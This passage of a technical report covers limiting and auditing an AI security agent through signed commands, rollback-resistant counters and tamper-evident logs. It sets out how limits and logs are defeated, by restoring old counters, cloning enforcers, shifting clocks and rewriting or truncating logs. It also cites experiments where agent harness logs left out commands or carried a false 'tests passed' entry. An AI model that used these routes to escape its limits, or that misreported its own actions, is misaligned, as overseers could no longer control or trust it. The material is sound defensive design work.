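However, an ordinary HSM signs whatever an authorised program submits. An intruder who controls that program can request 5,000 signed isolation commands without ever seeing the key. To enforce a ceiling, the HSM has to check each command before signing it. Some models can run small programs that the owner supplies, so the hospital could put its enforcer there:

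1. The tool asks the HSM to approve the isolation of machine 312.
2. The HSM checks that machine 312 is not on the protected list and that the hourly and daily totals have room.
3. It adds one to each total and signs a message containing the command, the machine's number, a serial number and an expiry time.
4. The console delivers the message to the sensor on machine 312.
5. The sensor checks the signature, the machine's number and the expiry time, and confirms that it has not already used that serial number. It then isolates the machine.

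Without the serial number, an intruder could save a copy of the command and resend it to isolate machine 312 again each time staff reconnected it. The HSM would count only the original command. If the command didn't include the machine's number, one approval would work on all 5,000 machines.

This arrangement gives a hijacked tool very little to attack. The tool can send the HSM a short request in a fixed format, which is much easier to test than the files and network traffic that Airlock has to process. An SGX enclave could do the same job inside the main processor if the hospital didn't want a separate device.

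An HSM can only withhold a signature, so it cannot stop anything that works without one, such as an administrator logging in to a machine directly or an old console command that the sensors still accept. The hospital also has to trust the HSM's maker and anyone who can load a new program or change the protected list.

### Checking again at the target

Signing commands limits a security tool only if the receiving machine rejects unsigned ones. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) requires this second check. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one as a standard. Das, an independent inventor, has patent applications pending on parts of the design.

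In the draft, a protected component, such as a TEE or an HSM, approves one specific action. A separate component, located where the action takes effect, verifies the approval immediately before that happens. The approval contains a hash of the action's details, so an approval for a $50 refund fails if someone changes the amount to $5,000. Each approval works once, at one destination, for a short time.

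Unlike many stolen tokens, a stolen approval is useless by itself, because whoever presents it must also prove they hold a separate secret key. The late check also helps with revocation, because the target compares each approval with the current policy and rejects any issued before the policy changed. If the target cannot confirm the current policy, it blocks the action.

Das also requires owners to close alternative routes. If an agent can't isolate a machine through the approved tool but can do so from a command line or a web page, that route needs a check too. The hospital would have to apply the rule to its firewalls and identity service as well as its sensors. Das accepts that no software library can prove an owner has found every route.

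The draft comes with a working program that passes all 58 of its tests. In one test, 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval produced only one success. The checks took a median of 0.39 milliseconds. The program is ordinary Python with no hardware boundary, despite the words "hardware-enforced" in the draft's full title. It also treats attestation as a yes-or-no input, so the tests provide evidence about the rules but not about any device.

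The program also marks an approval as used before it carries out the action. If it crashes in between, the approval is lost and the action doesn't happen. This is the better way to fail for the hospital, because a crash might waste one of the tool's 20 hourly isolations but could never let the tool exceed that limit.

Target checks cannot replace a central enforcer. The sensor on one laptop cannot count how many other laptops the tool has isolated in the past hour, so the central enforcer has to keep the total. The sensor ensures that no command skips the count, but an attacker who controls the sensor can ignore this check. The hospital could reduce its dependence on the sensors by isolating laptops at the network switch they connect to, so that the check runs on equipment the tool's sensors don't control.

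### Comparing the placements

A small enforcer that signs commands, combined with checks at the sensors, seems best for the hospital. It puts the least software within the tool's reach, and the enforcer could run in an HSM or on an ordinary server that another team controls. Airlock makes more sense for an owner who has to run the tool and its enforcer on one computer that somebody else controls. A DPU fits a tool whose harmful actions all cross the network from a single machine.

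| Placement | What a hijacked tool can still reach | Who and what else the owner must trust | Main route around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same confidential virtual machine as the tool, with no division inside | The limit itself | The processor's maker | Rewriting the counter |
| Higher privilege level in the same machine (Omega) | The orchestrator's interface and any permitted service | AMD, and Omega's monitor and orchestrator | A harmful request that the policy permits |
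| Second confidential virtual machine (Airlock) | Two virtual devices and any permitted service | The processor's maker, its firmware and a Linux kernel | A harmful request that the policy permits |
| Network card (Sentry) | Its own computer, and whatever the proxy allows | NVIDIA and the card's administrators | Another network connection, or an action on the same computer |
| HSM that checks before signing | A short request in a fixed format | The HSM's maker and whoever can change its program | Any action that needs no signature |
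| Check at the target | Any target without a check | The software on every target | Taking over the target |
| Ordinary remote server | The server's network interface | The server's administrators | Any credential that works without the server |

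## Keeping a count that cannot be reset

The example hospital's enforcer needs a stored count and a clock to enforce a limit of 20 isolations an hour. A TEE protects the count in memory only while the enforcer is running. A crash or restart wipes that memory, so the enforcer has to save its count elsewhere, usually on a disk that the host controls.

Encrypting the saved file and adding an authentication code stops the host from reading or changing it. But the host can still perform a rollback, which means keeping an old copy and returning it later. The old copy will decrypt and pass the authentication check because the enforcer wrote it.

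### What a rollback does to the limit

Suppose the enforcer saves a file showing no isolations in the past hour, and the tool then isolates 20 machines. If an intruder who controls the host crashes the enforcer and restores the file, the tool can isolate 20 more. Restoring the file k times within the hour raises the limit from 20 to 20(k + 1). Nine restorations allow 200 isolations, and 249 allow the tool to isolate all 5,000 machines. The daily limit fails too if its total is in the same file.

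*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the messaging app Signal, which lets users back up secret keys under a short PIN. The backup service runs in a TEE and uses a saved counter to limit wrong guesses. Without protection against rollback, a dishonest cloud company could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the counter's earlier value and guess again.

*Hello Again* carried out a similar attack on a real laptop. On Windows, the laptop's TPM allows only one guess every ten minutes after 32 wrong PINs, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs should take 69 days. The researchers cut this to 40 hours by repeatedly restoring the TPM's old saved state. They needed physical access to the laptop.

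Rollbacks also happen by accident. An administrator who restores last night's backup after a disk failure also restores last night's count. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes Rebound, a system that blocks unauthorised restorations but permits those that a policy allows, and lets auditors check them.

### Two enforcers, each with the full budget

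An intruder can also start a second copy of the enforcer. If each copy has a budget of 20 isolations an hour and the tool divides its requests between them, the tool can isolate 40 machines an hour. With m copies, the limit is 20m.

Attestation doesn't reveal this, because every copy is the approved program on genuine hardware. Briongos, Karame and colleagues explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) that copies of one program on the same SGX computer share the same storage keys. Each copy of the enforcer could therefore decrypt the saved file, including any signing key in it, and the sensors would obey every copy.

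Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX designs and found 14 vulnerable to duplication. Three of the 14 already used a counter to prevent rollback. An enforcer that checks such a counter only at start-up would have the same weakness, since two copies that start from the newest file both pass the check.

The enforcer can prevent this by updating a shared record before every action and specifying the number of the entry to write. If two copies try to write entry 8, only one succeeds. The other has to read the new total before it tries again.

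Briongos and colleagues also built a detector that needs no shared record. Copies compete for the same part of the processor's cache, and each can measure the delays this causes. The detector was very accurate in their tests, but its results are statistical, so it would work better as an alarm than as a strict limit.

### Counters in hardware

A monotonic counter is a number in protected memory that can only go up. Each time the enforcer saves its file, it labels the file with the next number and raises the counter to match. After a restart, it rejects any file whose number is lower than the counter.

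TPMs include such counters, but they are slow and wear out. *CRISP* (2024) reports that one write takes about 25 milliseconds and that the counter lasts for 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports the same lifetime and about ten increments a second. The hospital's tool can isolate 100 machines and disable 240 accounts a day. If each of those 340 actions used one write, the counter would last about two to eleven years.

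The enforcer must not raise the counter for requests it refuses. If it did, a hijacked tool could send ten useless requests a second and wear out the weakest counters in little more than eight hours. Some TPM counters reduce wear by writing to permanent memory only at intervals, as the code in Android's *NV Increment* does.

A TPM counter is also only as safe as the memory that holds it. A separate TPM chip has its own permanent memory, but a firmware TPM stores its encrypted state on the same flash chip as the computer's start-up software. *Hello Again* rolled back this stored state.

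Intel once offered counters for SGX. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *ROTE* that an increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that about 1.05 million writes wore out the memory. Removing the battery that preserves the computer's settings or reinstalling Intel's software deleted the counters. Briongos and colleagues report that cloud computers do not offer them for SGX, and *CVM-Store* (2026) reports that confidential virtual machines lack them too.

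### Counts held by other machines

ROTE stores the number on a group of other computers, here called helpers. After a restart, the enforcer asks them for the latest number and compares it with its file. Let f be the number of helpers an attacker may control, and u the number that may be unreachable. The group then needs n helpers, where:

n = f + 2u + 1

With f and u both 1, there are four helpers. One may be unreachable, so the enforcer waits for three replies both when it updates the number and when it reads it. Any two sets of three helpers out of the four share at least two. The attacker controls at most one of those, so at least one honest helper returns the latest number.

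Matetic and colleagues measured update times of one or two milliseconds on a local network, but hundreds of milliseconds when the helpers were far apart. Distance has a security benefit, though, because helpers in one room probably share an administrator, and anyone who can reset them all can restore an old count.

The helpers can also be rolled back. *Chimera* (2026) describes a machine that votes in a group decision, returns to an earlier state and votes again. Nimble avoids this by never letting a helper restart with its old identity. Its helpers, called endorsers, are small programs in TEEs that keep the latest entry in memory and have no command for returning to an earlier one. If an endorser crashes, the operator replaces it. The enforcer accepts an answer only if a majority of endorsers have signed it along with a fresh nonce.

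Nimble has about 2,300 lines of trusted code, and Angel and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that its core protocol is safe. A typical update took under 2.5 milliseconds with in-memory storage and 30 to 40 milliseconds with cloud storage copied across regions, although some updates took up to two seconds.

If a majority of endorsers crash, Nimble stops answering. Its customers then have to restart it from a saved snapshot, which may be out of date. The hospital could recover more easily by treating the whole day's budget as spent and starting again the next day.

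Newer systems are faster or easier to adopt. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how to protect a whole file system by storing a short digest of it in an outside registry. An update takes 0.68 milliseconds. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) copies disk writes to other machines, so existing programs are protected without modification.

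CVM-Store saves time by confirming changes in batches. A crash can lose one batch in its safer mode and two in its faster mode. If a batch held five isolations, each rollback could give the tool five extra isolations in the safer mode or ten in the faster one. The hospital should wait for CVM-Store to confirm each isolation separately, and at 20 an hour it has ample time to do so.

The hospital probably doesn't need any of these services. If its enforcer is in an HSM with its own permanent memory, or on a server that another team controls, the tool can't reach the saved count. The other team would still have to keep the count out of its ordinary backups. An owner who runs the enforcer on someone else's computer has a much stronger reason to pay for an outside count.

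### Counting before acting

Das's program marks an approval as used before it acts, and the enforcer should likewise count each isolation before it happens. The procedure has three steps:

1. Reserve: the enforcer adds the isolation to the total and waits until the new total is safely stored.
2. Act: it signs the command and sends it.
3. Confirm: it records the sensor's reply.

| When the enforcer crashes | Isolations counted | Isolations carried out | Effect |
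|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservation | 0 | 0 | None |
| After the reservation, before the command | 1 | 0 | The tool loses one isolation |
| After the command, before the confirmation | 1 | 0 or 1 | The tool may lose one isolation |
| After the confirmation | 1 | 1 | None |

The enforcer reserves each isolation in the count before sending the command, so c crashes in an hour can only lower the limit, to 20 − c at worst. Twenty crashes could leave the tool with no isolations for that hour, but someone who can crash the enforcer at will can stop the tool anyway. If the enforcer counted afterwards, a crash between the command and the count would leave an isolation unrecorded, and an intruder who could time c such crashes in an hour would raise the limit to 20 + c.

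In the third row of the table, the enforcer shouldn't return the isolation to the budget, because the command may still be on its way. The enforcer can resend the command with the same serial number, and the sensor will ignore any duplicate.

Storing the new total can take two steps, and a crash can happen between them. In Angel and colleagues' design, a program first saves its new state, labelled with the next number, and then records a digest of that state in Nimble. If the saved state is one step ahead of Nimble's record after a restart, the program adds the missing entry. Retrying is safe because Nimble accepts only one entry for each number.

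Airlock, which runs its enforcer in a second confidential virtual machine, applies the same principle to its log. It opens a new secure web connection only after an outside ledger has stored the record of it. Abdollahi and colleagues measured an average wait of 259 milliseconds per connection, which added about 4% to total task time. A security tool could usually accept that delay before isolating a machine.

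### Who controls the clock

An enforcer with nowhere safe to keep its count could treat its budget as used up after every restart and approve nothing for an hour, so an intruder would gain nothing by restarting it. The hospital would be without its tool for an hour after each crash, or for a day if the daily limit worked the same way. The method also requires the enforcer to measure that hour correctly.

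Programs normally get the time from the operating system, which gets it from the hypervisor or from a server on the network. Anyone who controls one of these can change the time. Moving the clock forward by an hour makes the last 20 isolations look old and frees the budget. Slowing the clock or turning it back makes the tool wait longer for new budget, but also keeps approvals valid after they should have expired.

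Even with a correct clock, the host could get around an expiry check, because it decides when a protected program runs. It could pause the enforcer just after the enforcer has checked that an approval is still valid, and resume it hours later. The sensor guards against this by checking the expiry time itself.

Short-lived grants of authority make the enforcer's clock much less important. Suppose another team runs a server, called the issuer, that gives the enforcer a signed grant for a few isolations every 15 minutes. The enforcer attaches the grant to each command, and the sensors reject expired grants. A false clock on a sensor might let the tool use a grant after it expires, but would not let it create a new one.

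Five isolations per grant allow a long-run average of 20 an hour, which is the limit, but a 60-minute period can overlap five grants. The tool could use one grant at 10:14, the next three in full, and a fifth at 11:01, which makes 25 isolations in 47 minutes. Grants of four keep every 60-minute period within 20, but lower the long-run average to 16 an hour.

A rollback could still let the enforcer use one grant twice. To prevent this, the enforcer can create a new key each time it starts, keep it only in protected memory, and have the issuer name it in the grant. A restart destroys the key and makes the old grant useless, and the issuer treats that grant as used up. A second copy of the enforcer would have a different key and would have to draw on the same total. The issuer still needs a reliable count and clock, but they are now on a machine the tool cannot reach.

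The drawback is that the hospital's tool would have to stop within 15 minutes of losing its link to the issuer. A ship that loses contact for days would need a much larger and longer grant, and a single restart would erase that grant. The ship therefore still needs a hardware counter so that its enforcer can save the unused part of the grant and recover it safely.

### One counter or several budgets

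Suppose the hospital has four sites that share the limit of 20 isolations an hour. A single central counter lets any site use the whole budget, but a site that loses its connection cannot isolate any machines. The hospital could instead give each site its own budget of five, which satisfies Ye and Tan's conservation rule because the parts add up to 20. Each site can then keep working alone. But if ransomware infects 12 machines at one site, that site's tool can isolate only five of them while the other 15 isolations go unused.

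A mixture may work better. Each site could keep two isolations for emergencies and draw on a central pool of 12 for the rest.

| Arrangement | Most one site can isolate while connected | Most it can isolate while cut off | Most all four can isolate together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central counter | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Four budgets of 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Four budgets of 2 and a pool of 12 | 14 | 2 | 20 |

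Dividing the budget also limits the damage from a rollback. If an intruder restores the central count nine times in an hour, the sites can isolate 200 machines. If the intruder instead restores the count at one site with a budget of five, that site can isolate 50 machines and the other three 15 between them, for a total of 65. But the hospital now has four counts to protect, and the smaller sites may protect theirs less well.

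Sites could also lend each other unused budget. The lender should subtract the amount before the borrower adds it, so that a crash between the two steps loses some of the budget and never creates more.

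## Tamper-evident records

The enforcer's count limits how many machines the tool can isolate. After an incident, the hospital also needs a record of which machines the tool isolated, when, and under what rules. An intruder who had used the tool to take 20 machines offline would want to delete or alter that record.

A tamper-evident log reveals such changes but doesn't prevent them. Tamper-resistant storage makes changes difficult, for instance by keeping the log on a separate device that the computer can add to but not edit. Write-once storage, such as a recordable CD, physically cannot be overwritten. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography alone can never stop an intruder from deleting a log. They mention Cliff Stoll, who solved the problem by attaching a printer to a network computer. Cryptography can only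 make the deletion detectable, so somebody still has to check the log.

### A hash chain

If the log is an ordinary text file, anyone with administrator rights can change a line without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the earlier ones:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry i)

This is the calculation a TPM uses to extend a register, except that the log keeps every intermediate value. In this example, a number stands for the contents of each entry, and the same toy function multiplies the old value by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 5.

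| Entry | Original chain value | Chain value if an intruder changes entry 2 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: contents 31 | 66 | 66 |
| 2: contents 12 | 74 | 75 |
| 3: contents 45 | 63 | 70 |
| 4: contents 20 | 61 | 10 |

If the intruder changes entry 2 but not the stored values, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 75 instead of the logged 74. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries causes a similar mismatch.

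But the intruder can also cut entries off the end, because the first three entries, with the values 66, 74 and 63, still make a valid log. The hash function is public, so the intruder can also change entry 2, recalculate everything after it and store the new values 75, 70 and 10. Only someone who remembered that the log had four entries and ended at 61 would notice either change.

### Signatures and erased keys

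The enforcer can sign each chain value with a private key. An intruder who controls the disk but not the enforcer then cannot recalculate the chain, because the new values would need new signatures. But an intruder who takes over the enforcer gets the key and can sign an entirely new history.

Schneier and Kelsey prevent this by changing the key after every entry and destroying the old one. The method, slightly simplified, works like this:

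1. Before the log starts, the enforcer and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A(1).
2. For each entry i, the enforcer calculates the chain value and uses the key A(i) to produce an authentication code for it. Nobody can produce that code without the key.
3. The enforcer calculates the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases A(i).

An intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. Recovering an earlier key would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible, so the intruder can delete old entries but cannot write replacements. The trusted machine knows A(1), so it can recalculate every key and will find the gap. Schneier and Kelsey also have the machine write a closing entry when it finishes a log, so a log without one looks suspicious.

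Some later systems have got details wrong. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes one that stored its authentication codes unencrypted beside the log entries. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and restore an older code, making the log appear to have ended earlier. The paper's own system, Nitro, keeps one running code in memory and encrypts any copy it saves to disk.

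Erasing keys protects an entry only if the enforcer has used and erased that entry's key before the intruder takes control. Many systems save time by protecting entries in batches, but *HardLog* reports that this can leave entries exposed for tens of seconds. Nitro updates its code and key as each event happens. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it also lost almost no entries under heavy load, while the other systems lost 31–98%. Heavy load would not be a problem for an enforcer that allows 30 actions an hour, but it could be if the hospital also logged every file the tool read.

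Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) note in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* that the public cannot verify logs that depend on shared keys. The hospital's insurer, for example, would need the shared key A(1) to check the log, and anyone with A(1) can also forge it.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for machines that are often out of contact. They say a machine with a fast, reliable link should simply send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. The hospital has such a link. Erasing keys would help more on a ship that loses contact for days.

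### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To prove to the insurer that a particular isolation is in a chained log, the hospital has to supply every later entry, or at least its hash, so that the insurer can repeat the calculation to the end. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, is left.

Take the same four entries, and let the toy function combine two neighbours by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits:

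- entries 1 and 2: 31 × 7 + 12 = 229, which gives 29
- entries 3 and 4: 45 × 7 + 20 = 335, which gives 35
- root: 29 × 7 + 35 = 238, which gives 38

To prove that entry 3 is present, the hospital sends the insurer the entry (45) and two other values, 20 and 29. The insurer combines 45 with 20 to get 35, then 29 with 35 to get 38. If 38 matches the root the insurer already has, entry 3 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing about the other entries except their hashes.

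A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to a log. When the log had three entries, its root was the last two digits of 29 × 7 + 45 = 248, which is 48. The hospital now sends 29, 45 and 20. The insurer uses the first two numbers to rebuild the old root, 48, and all three to rebuild the new one, 38. Since both roots are computed from the same 29 and 45, nobody altered the first three entries between the two roots.

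Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries is 20 doublings of a single entry, so a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a version for a log of 80 million events. It could prove an event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

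The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), puts one marker byte in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without the markers, someone could pass off the two hashes in a pair as an entry.

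The hospital's tool can take at most 340 actions a day, so a log of only its actions would take about eight years to reach a million entries. Crosby and Wallach accept that a chain is workable at low volumes. A tree would be more useful to a vendor that kept one log for thousands of customers, because each customer could check its own entries without receiving everyone else's.

### Anchoring

Neither a chain nor a tree prevents a complete rewrite, because an intruder can recalculate a root as easily as a chain value. Anchoring solves this for older entries by having the hospital periodically deposit its latest chain value or root, along with the number of entries, with an outside party.

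Suppose it deposits "4 entries, 61" at noon. An intruder who arrives at one o'clock cannot remove entry 4 or alter any of the four undetected, because no altered log will have 61 as its fourth value. Entries written after noon are not protected in this way until the next anchor. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, also depends on an outside anchor. Someone with full control of its database could rewrite the whole chain, and only the anchor would reveal it.

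Anchoring also exposes a log with two versions. A dishonest hospital could show one version to its insurer and another to a regulator, and each would pass every check on its own. If the insurer and regulator both compare their versions with the same anchor, at least one will find a mismatch. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a Certificate Transparency log could also show different versions to different readers, and therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

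*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests these protections by adding them one at a time to a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions, tampering with the log at ten positions, and counting how often a checking program detects the tampering.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
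| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The results for the chain and the tree are probably too favourable, because the simulated intruder apparently didn't recalculate the later hashes. A competent intruder would recalculate them, and then only the anchor would reveal the tampering.

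Bindschaedler and colleagues store their anchors on a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers. Anchoring after every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. If the agent produced one event a second, up to 100 seconds of its history would be exposed at any time. Anchoring after every 1,000 events would cut the cost to a tenth but leave up to about 17 minutes exposed.

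They recommend a public blockchain mainly for parties who have not agreed in advance on who will hold the anchors. The hospital and its insurer could agree on an ordinary timestamping service, which may be simpler and cheaper. The hospital should anchor at fixed intervals rather than after a set number of events, because even at its full hourly rate the tool would need more than three hours to fill a batch of 100 actions.

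An anchor contains only a digest, so it cannot restore a deleted log. The hospital needs a copy of the entries somewhere the intruder can't reach.

### Airlock's agent ledger

Airlock combines most of these methods in a program called the agent ledger, which runs in the enforcer's own confidential virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues anchor its records in Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The program keeps four kinds of record:

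- each policy that the enforcer loads, with its hash;
- each decision about a file;
- each connection that the agent's sandbox opens, with its destination;
- each connection or address lookup that actually leaves the enforcer's machine.

The last two kinds let an investigator compare what the agent asked for with what went out. Files produce far more records than connections do, so the program records every creation, renaming and deletion but combines the reads and writes of each open file into one record.

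The program numbers the records and chains them with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Every two seconds, it builds a Merkle tree over the new records and sends the root and the latest chain value to Microsoft's service, which returns a signed receipt. It also sends up to 8 kilobytes of the records and a count of any that didn't fit, so an intruder who later deletes the local log can't destroy the records already sent. When nothing is happening, the program still writes a record every ten seconds so a reader can distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

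Microsoft's service accepts entries only from the holder of a registered key. This shows which key was used to write an entry, but not which software used it. Airlock links the key to the software by putting the enforcer's attestation at the start of the chain. The attestation contains a hash of the key's certificate and a hash that identifies the current start-up, and every entry also identifies that start-up. If someone copied a genuine attestation to the front of a forged log, the forged entries would have the wrong key or identify the wrong start-up.

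New HTTPS connections wait until their records are anchored, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the machine. The program sends these records without waiting for the two seconds to pass. File accesses go ahead immediately, and their records follow with the next group.

The outside service typically takes 213 milliseconds to respond, which accounts for most of the 259-millisecond wait. In the researchers' tests, a task opened 14.6 new HTTPS connections on average, largely to reach the language model. Mean time per task rose from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. Recording all 236,000 file requests in the busiest run took only 0.16 seconds. Making each file access wait for the outside service would have been far too slow.

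An intruder who also takes over the enforcer's machine can erase the last few seconds of unanchored records, which cover file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests. Records of new HTTPS connections are safe because each is anchored before its connection opens. The intruder can also write any new records they like from then on, and no form of logging can prevent this while they control the program that writes the log.

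Airlock delays connections rather than individual commands, which is too coarse for a security tool. One HTTPS connection to the hospital's console could carry all 20 isolation commands, and the log would show only that the tool had connected. The hospital's enforcer should write and anchor a separate log entry for each command.

### What an entry should contain

An entry for one isolation might look like this:

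| Field | Example | What it helps an investigator find |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and time | 4817, at 10:14:06 | The matching command at the sensor |
| Proposed action | Isolate a machine | What the tool tried to do |
| Target | Machine 312 | Who was affected |
| Ceiling version | Hash of the ceiling file | Which limits applied at the time |
| Verdict | Allowed | Whether the enforcer decided correctly |
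| Budget left | 6 this hour, 41 today | A count that someone has reset |
| Result | Sensor confirmed at 10:14:07 | Whether the action took effect |

Recording the remaining budget is useful because an investigator can also work it out from earlier entries and compare the two. If the entries add up to 14 isolations in the past hour but the enforcer recorded 20 left, somebody has probably restored an old count or started a second enforcer.

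Bindschaedler and colleagues record more than this, including any human approval, the versions of the software involved and hashes of the documents the agent had read. The hashes would help the hospital trace a bad isolation to the email that caused it. The researchers leave out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and some providers forbid customers to log it. Storing each item in its own field also makes the records easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, so the difference may be smaller in real investigations.

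Several individual drafts submitted to the IETF propose standard formats for these records, but the IETF has not adopted them. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) includes the attempted action, the time, the policy decision and the outcome. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) makes the agent's identity a mandatory field. Dembowski (2026) puts a hash of the policy in every signed entry, so nobody can later claim a different policy was in force.

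Some entries will contain personal data that the hospital must eventually delete. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents and chains only a digest of them, so the hospital could erase the contents of an old entry without breaking the chain. It could still verify that the entry existed and what the enforcer decided.

### Recording before or after the action

As with the count, the enforcer should write its entry before it sends the command, because a crash could otherwise leave a machine offline with no record of why. With this order, the log may contain an entry for an isolation that never happened, but staff can check the machine.

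The enforcer can avoid most of the confusion by writing two entries with the same serial number. It writes the first, which contains everything except the result, when it reserves the isolation in its count. It writes the second, which adds the result, once the sensor replies. If the second entry is missing, staff know which machine to check. A refused action needs only one entry, which goes into the chain before anyone attempts the action under Dembowski's format. A hijacked tool might send thousands of requests just to fill the log with refusals, so the enforcer should combine repeated ones, much as Airlock combines file reads.

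Ideally the enforcer would also anchor the first entry before the command goes out. But an attack may cut the hospital's internet connection, and a tool that required an outside anchor could not then isolate anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues let actions continue without an anchor during an outage and accept the longer exposure. The hospital could do the same and keep a temporary copy of the entries on write-once storage in the building.

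Tamper-evident records don't help if the program that writes the log leaves an action out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent harness's own log detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected all of them.

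## What makes a record independent

The hash chain in that experiment worked as designed. It showed that nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it, but the harness had written something false. A useful record of the tool's actions needs four separate properties:

- Integrity: nobody has changed the entries since the enforcer wrote them.
- Completeness: no action is missing.
- Truth: each entry matches what happened.
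- Disclosure: someone outside the organisation sees the record.

### How a perfect chain can fail

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *Hearsay* and also found records that were incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one command per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single command, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked commands that the model had issued. A hash chain over these records would still verify, because every entry is genuine.

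To test whether verification would catch a false entry, the researchers made another coding tool, aider, add to its log a sentence that the model had never written. One such sentence reported that the tests had passed. The chain still verified in all 14 runs.

Disclosure can fail even if the log is complete and accurate. The example hospital could keep a perfect log of its tool isolating 20 healthy machines in an hour and still tell its insurer that nothing went wrong. An outside anchor wouldn't help the insurer, because it can't read the entries from a digest.

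### Independent of whom?

A log can be independent of one party but controlled by another, so the hospital has to decide which parties it wants the record to be independent of.

| The record should be independent of | Who generates it | Who signs it | Who stores it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding software | The enforcer | The enforcer, with a key the tool cannot use | A server the tool cannot write to | The hospital's security team |
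| The enforcer | The sensors that carry out its commands | Each sensor, with its own key | A server the enforcer cannot write to | Someone who compares both logs |
| The machine's administrator | The enforcer and sensors | Hardware that won't release its keys | A server run by another team, with an outside anchor | The other team |
| The hospital | Equipment that another company runs | That company | That company | The insurer or a regulator |
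| The tool's vendor | Equipment from a different maker | A key the vendor doesn't hold | Storage outside the vendor's cloud | The hospital or its auditor |

The first two rows are easy, but the fourth is difficult because the hospital owns almost everything that can observe an isolation there.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how much software the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how strong the evidence is. On the evidence scale, the agent's own account gets 0, logs that a provider controls get 1, signed records with outside witnesses get 2, and records from attested software get 3. Even grade 3 evidence is unreliable if an attacker breaks the hardware behind the attestation.

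The audit's overall grade is its lowest score on any scale. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would score 0 overall if it used the tool's own language model to review the tool's account of itself. The rule is crude because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, a 2 on one scale may not be equivalent to a 2 on another. But it stops a hospital from making up for a poor log by hiring a prestigious auditor.

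### The tool's own log

Most agents write their own logs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

Reading a record more carefully does not reliably reveal that it was altered. The researchers altered each of 115 records in one place, then showed altered and unaltered copies to three language models and 20 people. The model with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the unaltered ones. People voting in groups of three flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the unaltered ones.

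The hospital can still use the tool's log to learn why the tool classified a machine as infected, but it shouldn't use the log to prove what the tool did.

### A log on the hospital's own network card

A protected network card, such as one that runs NVIDIA Sentry, could generate and sign a log that neither the tool nor an intruder in the computer's kernel can rewrite. But the hospital owns the card, and its network administrators can change the card's software and decide which connections pass through it, so the log is independent of the tool but not of the hospital.

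Attestation would let the insurer check which logging program the card had loaded, and an outside anchor would expose any later rewriting of old entries. Neither would reveal an isolation command sent over another connection, and the insurer would also have to trust NVIDIA.

### An outside ledger with two histories

An anchor works only if its keeper shows every reader the same anchor. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call it "equivocation" when a service gives different readers conflicting proofs about the same position in a log.

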